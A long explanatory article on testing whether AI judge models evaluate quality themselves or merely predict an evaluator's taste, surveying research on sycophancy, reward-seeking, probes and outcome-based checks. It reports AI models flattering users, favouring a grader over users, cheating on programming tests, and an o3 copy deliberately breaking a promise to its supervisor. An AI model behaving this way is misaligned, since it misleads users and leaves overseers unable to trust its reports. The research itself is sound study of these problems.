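Besides random sampling, the change in wording could itself shift the scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites research in which small rewordings of a prompt substantially altered judge models' verdicts, even though the meaning stayed the same. The developer should therefore try adding something irrelevant to the prompt, for example that the reader prefers tea to coffee. If that moves the average by 0.2, rewording alone could account for a shift of 0.3, but a shift of 1.5 still needs another explanation.

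Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of this test on five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again, adding that the user liked the passage, disliked it, had written it or hadn't written it. The assistants often gave more positive comments when the user said they liked the passage or had written it, and more negative ones when the user said they disliked it. The paper calls this feedback sycophancy. To measure it, the researchers calculate how often the new comments are more positive than the original ones, and compare the rate when the user implies approval with the rate when the user implies disapproval.

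They also looked for a cause in the data that developers use to train assistants. In 15,000 pairs of answers, people tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal. They also tended to prefer truthful answers, so training on their preferences would have encouraged both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

A more recent experiment used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, first asked seven models to comment on what the narrator of each post had done, as if the narrator were a stranger. They then sent the same 200 posts as messages from the user. These are the results for three of the models:

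| Model | Posts where it criticised the stranger | Criticisms it withheld from the user | Favourable verdicts that became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 27.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% |

Random variation would also have turned some favourable verdicts critical, which hardly ever happened. Most models became even more lenient when told about the user's mood, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. But only the stranger's version of a post came with a request for an evaluation, so the models may have criticised the user's version less partly because they treated it as conversation. The posts are also about conduct, so the percentages may not apply to essays.

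Li and colleagues describe the model's verdict on the stranger as its independent evaluation. It is independent of the user, but it could still be a prediction of what most people would say about the stranger.

A change in a model's comments doesn't have to mean a change in its assessment, either. A model might rate an essay a 4 but word its comments politely for the author, and prompts can change how polite it is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered the positivity score of Llama 3.1 8B's feedback from 49.4 to 25.3 or 34.9, depending on the prompt. The model may have deferred less to the user or become harsher with everybody. Telling which requires comparing its feedback for different users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a scale for such comparisons. A response gets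 a 5 if it is as balanced as one written for no particular user, and a 1 if it leans heavily toward the user's stated preference.

The choice of essays can also affect how much deference a test detects. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested factual questions and found that models changed their answers on as many as 10–20% of them depending on what the user suggested. More capable models did this less. Answers hardly changed when the model already gave them a very high or very low probability, so a test that used only brilliant and terrible essays could miss a lot of deference.

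Some changes in verdict are reasonable. If a prompt mentions that a good editor admired the essay, a sensible judge would treat that as evidence of its quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes research in which cues such as a majority opinion raised judge models' scores for wrong mathematical solutions. Deferring to the majority was a mistake there because the models could have checked the mathematics, but it might be wise with a difficult poem. When testing for independent judgement, the safest details to change in the prompt are therefore those that have no bearing on quality, such as whether the user likes elegant prose.

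### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may recognise a prompt about the reader's taste as a test and respond as it thinks the testers would like, or it may not believe the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by changing the model's beliefs through training. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

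The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One collection describes a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing. A second collection swaps the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

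If $R$ is the share of a copy's solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over users' preferences. An earlier attempt showed why the documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

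To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model had. The method also worked on models that Redwood Research had trained separately, using rewards that encouraged cheating on programming tests. One of these favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

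They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested three aspects of programming style on 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices among the other three changed much less, so it hadn't just become more obedient to anyone the documents mentioned.

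Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One collection of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. An early copy of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%. In one transcript, the late copy described its planned action as explicit deception in its reasoning, then carried it out.

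That transcript suggests why the results don't transfer directly to judge models. The late copy seems to have recognised that the option was dishonest and chosen it anyway. A judge model might work out that the streetlight essay deserves a 4 but report a 9 because it expects its grader to prefer a 9. The experiment measures how much a belief about the grader changes what a model does, but not whether it changes the model's own assessment. The style experiments gave the model nothing to assess, because neither way of writing a list is better.

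The researchers didn't test quality ratings. In a comment under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of them said the method could probably measure sycophancy too, but they hadn't explored its other uses much. To test the magazine's model, one copy could be trained on documents in which its grader loves elegant prose and the magazine's readers want sound evidence, and another on documents that swap these preferences. If the two copies gave the streetlight essay very different marks, the model would be following its grader.

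If they gave it the same mark, the result would be harder to interpret. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complicated settings, and the researchers had to adjust their training method many times before it worked reliably. The trend in o3 also comes from a single training run and didn't recur in Olmo 3.

### Asking two questions

The developer can also ask the model how good the essay is and, in a fresh conversation, what mark the editor would give it. A model that can both judge the streetlight essay and predict the editor's mark should answer 4 to the first question and 9 to the second, while a model that can only predict her mark should answer 9 to both.

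A model that tries to judge the essay but overlooks the table would do the same. A third question can separate these two cases: What happened to burglaries in the next town, and what does that mean for the essay's argument? If the model explains the problem correctly and still rates the essay's quality at 9, it had the information and didn't use it in its rating.

Over many essays, the developer can compare the gap between a model's two answers with what the editor actually does. In the earlier example, her bias $B$ had a variance of 0.25 and her noise a variance of 0.5. A model that answered both questions perfectly would have a gap of exactly $B$. Her next mark would differ from the model's quality rating by $B + N'$, where $N'$ is fresh noise, so the correlation between the gap and that difference would be

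$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.58.$$

If the tastes the model attributed to her were unrelated to her real ones, the correlation would be about zero. A good result shows that the model can distinguish her opinion from its own quality ratings. It doesn't show that those ratings are right, because a model that answered the first question by predicting the opinions of the magazine's subscribers could also get a good result.

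The pseudonymous essayist Philosophy Bear tried both questions on essays that a large group of people had already rated in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where readers score each other's essays. Before the experiment, Philosophy Bear (2026) warned in *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?* that a model asked to predict a particular readership often predicts a parody of it. For example, if an essay mentions Bayesian reasoning, the model may predict that these readers will love the essay.

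In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, two of Anthropic's models, the small Haiku and the larger Opus, compared each of 57 of the essays with ten others and scored it from 0 to 10 for quality. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the readers' five finalists in the sample were also in the models' top five, and the other came 19th. Opus then predicted how the essays would do with these readers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking.

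The difference between 0.76 and 0.82 may not be due to prediction alone, because the first figure combines two models and the second uses only one. Opus also wrote a short assessment of how readers would receive each essay before predicting its score, but gave its quality scores without any reasoning. When Philosophy Bear compared Opus's predictions with Opus's quality scores, the best available analysis gave a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence of a difference.

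Opus's predictions did show the parody, though, by favouring essays with stereotypically masculine content (a correlation of about 0.35). Neither the readers' real ranking nor Opus's quality scores showed this preference. This could be a fluke, since there were so few essays and many other features were checked. But it illustrates how a model can match people more closely overall while being systematically wrong about them. Philosophy Bear suspects that the predictions are better than the quality scores for forecasting the contest's results, but worse for judging what the essays deserve.

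Comparing only overall correlations can also hide differences. In the TASTE study, Claude Fable 5 had the same agreement score for both questions, but it could still have chosen differently on many pairs. Those pairs would show whether it treats the questions differently.

### Using work that the evaluator misjudged

A magazine could collect conflict items by recording every mark the editor later corrects, along with her reasons. The developer would keep these essays out of the training data and check whether the model's marks match her corrected ones, as a judge's should, or her original ones. The developer may learn more from twenty good conflict items than from a thousand ordinary essays.

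They can also expose a model that passes when the developer changes who is asking. Training on the editor's marks may teach a model her taste without giving it any idea of her as a person. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, which a model can earn consistently without any concept of a grader. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult programming test as one to skip, which earns reward without any reasoning about who gives it.

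The table shows hypothetical marks for the streetlight essay, first when the editor asks and then when a statistician who finds most prose tiresome asks. The editor's corrected mark is 4.

| Model | The editor is asking | The statistician is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the essay | 4 | 4 |
| Predicts whoever is asking | 9 | 3 |
| Has absorbed the editor's taste | 9 | 9 |

The model that has absorbed the editor's taste gives verdicts as steady as those of the model that judges independently, because nothing in the prompt, including fictional documents about its grader, would change what it learned from her marks. Unlike the human simulator in the diamond example, it makes the editor's mistakes without predicting what she would think. It resembles an assistant who has worked for her so long that he now loves fine prose and skips tables himself. He would give the essay a 9 no matter who asked,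 and only the corrected mark shows that he is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested something close to conflict items. They chose 15 famous poems that the AI assistants could attribute correctly, then attributed each poem to the wrong poet and asked the assistants to analyse it. The assistants often repeated the error. One could correctly attribute "Song" to John Donne, but attributed it to Sylvia Plath when the user did. Because the mistake was in the prompt, the result shows deference to the person asking rather than absorbed taste, and it concerns a fact rather than quality. It still shows that a model can repeat a user's mistake even when it can give the right answer.

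Conflict items can be misleading if the original error was only noise. Suppose the editor gives a decent essay a 3 after a bad night, then a week later changes it to the 6 she would usually give. A perfect predictor of her usual scores would have given it a 6, matching the corrected score without judging the essay. The useful items are those like the streetlight essay, which she would keep misjudging until somebody showed her the flaw.

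The corrections may also mostly go in one direction. If the editor usually lowers her marks, a model that is harsh about everything will agree with her corrections. The developer can address this by editing the essay's table so that burglaries in the next town stay at 200. The comparison then supports crediting the streetlights, and the essay might deserve an 8. A model that judges the essay should raise its mark from 4 to about 8, a harsh model should keep its mark low, and a model that skips tables should stay at 9.

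A model that passes may still be predicting what the editor would say after reflection. The collection can also include only errors that somebody noticed and she accepted, so it can't test whether the model can detect a kind of flaw that neither she nor her colleagues have ever noticed.

### Changing the criteria

A developer can also change the rubric while keeping the essay and the evaluator the same. The streetlight essay should get a 9 under a rubric that covers only prose, and perhaps a 2 under one that covers only whether the evidence supports the thesis. A model with a fixed preference for elegant writing would give it high marks both times.

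Murugadoss and colleagues tested a milder change, in how much the prompt explains. They compared judge models' ratings with human ratings on eight datasets, using a prompt that asked only about quality, one that named a criterion such as "logicality", and one with the full rubric. They also tried perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text and doesn't involve asking it anything. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

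| Model | Perplexity | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Adding the full rubric to a prompt that already named the criterion hardly improved GPT-4 Turbo's ratings and made Phi-3's worse. The rubric might not have affected the models' ratings because they ignored it, but GPT-4 Turbo may not have needed a definition of "logicality". The perplexity results are more worrying because, even with the full rubric, Mistral's ratings matched human ratings less closely than perplexity did, which measures how predictable the text is to the model. For criteria about the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity reached a correlation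 of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted ratings. People and models may both favour conventional prose, so a model could get a respectable agreement score on these criteria just by rating predictable text highly.

All the prompts in that study favour roughly the same qualities. A harder test would reverse the criteria or separate two that usually go together. The developer would again need to know how much the ratings change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites a finding by Bhat and Varma that the amount of change depends more on how easily the quality being rated can be verified than on the size of the model. A judge model should therefore rate whether an essay gives its sources more consistently than whether it is insightful. A one-point shift would mean more in the rating for sources.

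A model can follow the new rubric without judging quality. If the rubric rewards length, a model that follows it will give high marks to long, bad essays. A model that predicts people could also follow the rubric, by estimating how someone using it would mark the essay. Changing the rubric is therefore a good way to detect a fixed preference, but it is much less useful for telling judgement from prediction.

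Researchers can look for a similar problem without changing the rubric, by checking whether a model's overall verdict follows from its own scores on each criterion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to 500 difficult questions for chatbots. The judge scores each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. If $f_1$ to $f_5$ are the five scores and $o$ is the overall verdict, the simplest version fits the equation

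$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \dots + \beta_5 f_5 + \epsilon,$$

where the $\beta$s are the weights that fit best and $\epsilon$ is whatever they can't explain. A second version allows for curves and for criteria that interact. The schematic adherence is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that the better version explains.

The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and between 87.4% and 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, falling to 70.8% with reasoning. Nobody knows what accounts for the unexplained part. It could be a hidden preference, random variation, or something important about an answer that the five criteria leave out. When the researchers couldn't extract a verdict from a judge's output, they recorded it as no preference, which may have raised the unexplained share for some models.

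High adherence wouldn't show on its own that a verdict is sound either. Feuer and colleagues found that the five criteria often produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations above 0.93, as if the judges had formed one general impression and repeated it five times. A model with the editor's taste could give the streetlight essay a 9 for prose, a 9 for evidence and a 9 overall. Its verdict would follow from its scores even though the score for evidence was wrong.

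## Can a model's internal activity show which of the two it is doing?

When the magazine's model gives the streetlight essay a 9, its output doesn't show why. The model may have missed the problem with the table, or it may have detected the problem and still given the mark it expected from the editor. The developer can ask the model about the table, but the answer is only more output. The developer can also examine the model's internal activity, because they have every number in the calculation that produced the rating.

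A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

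$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b).$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of activations from one layer, $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Goldberg's models of clinicians worked in much the same way, but used 11 test scores instead of thousands of activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output rises as a text's activations move in that direction.

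A model might represent "this essay is good" separately from "the editor will think this essay is good". If so, a probe for the first would give the streetlight essay a low score, and a probe for the second would give it a high one. The developer could then use the first probe as the judge instead of the model's output, which would be like finding a direct translator already inside the model.

### Searching for truth without labels

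Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples, so the probe can learn the labellers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. From each version's activations, the researchers subtract the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". They then look for the weights that minimise this quantity, averaged over many questions:

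$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The probe assigns probability $p^+$ to the "Yes" version being true and $p^-$ to the "No" version being true. The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. The two terms total 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for 1 and 0.

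Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe with access to the right answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the right answers were still in the activations when the model's output was wrong.

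### Whose opinion does the probe find?

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the consistency and confidence terms don't single out truth. Any feature that sorts questions into two groups can be written as $h$, which is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version of a question and $1 - h$ for the "No" version is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so it gets the best possible score. The proof doesn't require $h$ to be related to truth. If the question is whether an essay is good, $h$ could represent whether the editor would like it.

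The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. That depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews with a question about whether each was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly but did no better than chance at identifying whether the review was positive.

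Next, the researchers added a character named Alice to the prompt, described her as an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes' outputs mostly matched Alice's opinion, regardless of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

A third experiment comes closest to the editor's case, because the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text being judged. Instead, it showed her sorting other texts by topic. She was always right except on texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights. Two other methods that use no labels were mostly accurate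 here, though both had followed Alice's opinions when the prompt stated them.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have got the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Either way, it wasn't measuring the model's own assessment of the review.

Researchers could add further conditions, such as requiring that if essay A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A coherent person's beliefs satisfy the same logic as the truth, and representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict text from the internet. Extra conditions would rule out only the sets of beliefs that are incoherent. The objection seems stronger for quality than for facts, because a steady preference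 for lovely prose need not contradict anything else the editor believes, whereas a false belief about burglary figures eventually may.

### Models that are wrong for Bob

Labels can help if they come from cases that people can check and the probe still works on other cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. He also calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words, which is a cruder version of the editor's bias towards fine prose.

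The researchers then trained probes using only prompts with Alice's name. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same on these prompts, so a probe could have learned to detect either. The two differ when the prompt has Bob's name. The researchers measured how often a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one; guessing would score 0.5. On this measure, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

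In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type scored 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the right answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, so the best type recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, even though its supposed advantage was that it could work on unlabelled data.

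Probes on the middle layers generally matched the truth, while some on later layers matched whatever the model was going to output. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wang and colleagues, who traced models' agreement with users' false beliefs to late layers that override what the models have learned.

A model can therefore give a particular person's wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe no more accurate than the model's output or a human rater can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Similarly, a second judge adds evidence to the editor's mark when the judge's errors are unrelated to the editor's.

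But the quirky models' fine-tuning included the right answers under Alice's name, whereas the magazine's model trained only on the editor's marks. Nothing in that training rewarded it for working out what the streetlight essay deserves. It also has no cue like Bob's name, which makes the quirky models change their answers. A model that has absorbed the editor's taste may contain no better assessment for a probe to find.

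### Probing judge models

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) applied probes to models acting as judges. Their main test used LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the one that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts of 50 judge models matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Probes on the same models' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

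Much of that improvement could come from the probes detecting answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So a judge model can wrongly choose an attractive answer even though its activations contain information that favours the other one.

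The gain was largest on benchmarks where length predicted the labels well, and close to zero where length predicted them poorly. Probes did no better than the model's own scores on two tasks where the model rated one answer at a time against a rubric, as the magazine's model rates essays.

These probes were also trained and tested on human preferences, so their accuracy is another measure of agreement with people. On one benchmark they matched the labels 75.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. Detecting quality could produce this result, but so could predicting an evaluator's average verdict, because that prediction can agree with the evaluator more closely than another person does.

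Mukherjee and Sitaram found the same pattern in reward models. The correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for readings from a middle layer than for the final score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) probes reward models for six kinds of preference separately, which could help developers find out which ones a model has learned. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces judge models' assessments to a compact "latent evaluator" in the middle and later layers, with other parts of the model converting them into the requested format. None of these studies establishes whether the models are assessing an answer's quality or predicting how a human reader would react to it.

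Finding information in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can read the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model relied on the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but not the third, the one that would show whether a model is judging or predicting. In one experiment, they removed the direction that represents length from the models' activations. The bias towards longer answers disappeared, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before.

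### Representations of users and graders

Researchers have also looked for a model's representation of its evaluator, and Højmark and colleagues review Anthropic's evidence. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs in the activations that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common as training went on. Anthropic's researchers then used steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

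Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports less of this awareness in ordinary use than in training. A model may also represent what kind of grader it has. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction that runs from human graders to automated ones. The human end is associated with words such as "thoughtful" and "insightful", and the automated end with programming terms.

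To separate a model's own view from the user's, it helps to distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from giving in to one who is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions in the model's internal activity for these two behaviours and for praise, and each could be steered independently. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so the model wasn't agreeing with wrong users simply because it didn't know the answer.

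That is encouraging for facts, but the praise in that study was directed at the user, and the researchers didn't try to separate deserved praise from flattery. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise from models exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which is the case developers of judge models care about most. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* cautions that a remedy for deference on facts may not work for inflated feedback. It also found that deference and useful learning from a user rely on some of the same internal components, so suppressing deference may also weaken that learning.

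Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested directly whether findings about facts carry over to opinions. They trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user's false claim, then used them to detect when it dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They also did the reverse. The scores use the same scale as Mallen's, on which 0.5 is guessing:

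| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds of deference in much the same way, while Llama doesn't. A developer would therefore have to check each model before trusting a probe for deference on facts to work on matters of opinion.

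### Where would the labels come from?

Mallen and colleagues could check their probes against an answer key. For essays, the closest equivalent is an evaluator's marks, so a probe that the developer trains on the editor's marks will learn to give the streetlight essay a 9.

Easy, undisputed cases might supply better labels. The developer could create them by damaging copies of sound essays. If a copy has its steps in the wrong order, or a conclusion that contradicts its figures, nobody needs to rate it to know it is worse. Results from the quirky models give some reason to hope that a probe trained on such pairs would also work on harder cases.

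The editor would also prefer the undamaged essays, so these pairs can't distinguish a probe for quality from a probe for her opinion. The developer would need manufactured conflict items, which are easy to settle but go against the editor's habits, such as a beautiful essay with an obvious arithmetic error paired with a clumsy essay that gets the sum right. It would also help to present each pair with prompts that name readers of different tastes, because a probe that tracks the reader would then fail.

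An experiment with factual questions shows that even this may not be enough. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to undisputed questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly, the probe soon began to classify wrong answers as factual. A probe for ethics flipped too. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the factual probe's training data, so that it had to separate factual answers from wrong ones both with and without the opposite-day instruction.

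The improved probe remained accurate on undisputed questions throughout longer conversations, but its classifications flipped on the questions under discussion. After a conversation about AI consciousness, for example, it classified the claim that the model has subjective experiences as factual. The probe's failure on disputed questions therefore could not be detected by testing it on undisputed ones. Lampinen and colleagues used extreme conversations, including one in which the model describes itself as a god. The effect was much weaker when the model read a text clearly labelled as science fiction. An essay may therefore affect the probe less, but it could still have some effect because it is also a long text that argues for a disputed conclusion.

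Hard essays may also differ in kind from easy ones. Mallen's hard sums were larger than the easy ones, but the same rule determined the right answer. A probe trained on contradictions and missing steps might well flag the table about the next town. There is much less reason to expect it to detect an original idea, or to settle a conceptual question where careful readers disagree about what counts as a flaw.

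If the developer had a good probe for quality and another for the editor's marks, steering could show which of the two the model relies on. Because the editor is competent, the directions found by the two probes would overlap, so the developer should remove only the part of the editor direction that the quality direction doesn't share. If the streetlight essay's mark then fell from 9 to about 4 while the marks for ordinary essays barely moved, that would be good evidence that the model had been predicting the editor's marks. If nothing changed, the result would be less informative, because a model that has learned her taste might have no separate representation of her to remove.

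## Can a model's judgement be tested against outcomes instead of ratings?

A developer who wants to check a probe or a judge model needs right answers, which can come from sources other than the editor's marks. Suppose the magazine prints the streetlight essay. Readers vote it the best piece in the issue, other writers quote it, and a few of them start writing about streetlights too. Then the council picks half the town's streets at random and switches off their new lights for a year. Burglaries are just as common on the lit streets as on the dark ones.

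The votes, quotations and new articles all depend on what people thought of the essay. If those people share the editor's weakness for good prose, a model could predict all three by predicting what people like her would think, and still be wrong about the streetlights. Knowing what readers like doesn't help predict the burglaries. The table ranks some common outcomes from most to least dependent on people's preferences.

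| Outcome | What decides it | Is knowing people's tastes enough to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' votes | What readers enjoy | Yes |
| Publication in a leading journal | What editors and reviewers value | Yes |
| Citations | What later authors find useful to cite | Mostly, though authors may drop work that fails |
| Later work in the field | What researchers choose to pursue and manage to finish | Partly, because a project has to work well enough to publish |
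| An experiment's result | Measurement | No |

### Readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Votes reflect more than enjoyment, since older stories have had more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. Without this balancing, the model they trained was strongly biased towards the longer story in most cases.

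Models trained on 43,827 of these pairs picked the more popular story in 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges without this training. Fein and colleagues then had two OpenAI models write new stories for 40 prompts. One of the trained models chose the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 paid readers said which of the two they preferred. The readers agreed with the model only 56.4% of the time, a poor result on what is roughly a cross-rater test. But the stories had changed as well as the readers, since people wrote the first set and AI wrote the second, so the drop doesn't show how much of the 78% reflected one forum's taste.

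The result also depends on which readers vote. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. The two kinds of reader can also disagree with each other, so a model that predicted one group's preferences well could look like a poor judge to the other. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to the output of prompted AI models 82.7% of the time, and lay readers 44% of the time. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow.

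One could reply that a story's quality depends entirely on what people think of it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 317 million preference judgements, adopts the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's view that a domain is creative when its experts, rather than fixed criteria, decide what its products are worth. If that is right, a model only needs to predict the experts' judgements to judge stories well. But someone still has to decide who the experts are, and votes on Reddit can't determine that.

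### Where the work was published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested models against the decisions of academic journals. They took recent articles from eight social sciences and reduced each to a pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Models rated each pitch exceptional, strong, fair or limited, and a rating counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the article. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same 120 pitches.

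| Rater | Correct ratings in management |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models of March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| The best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| A single expert, on average | 36.2% |
| The experts' most common rating, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
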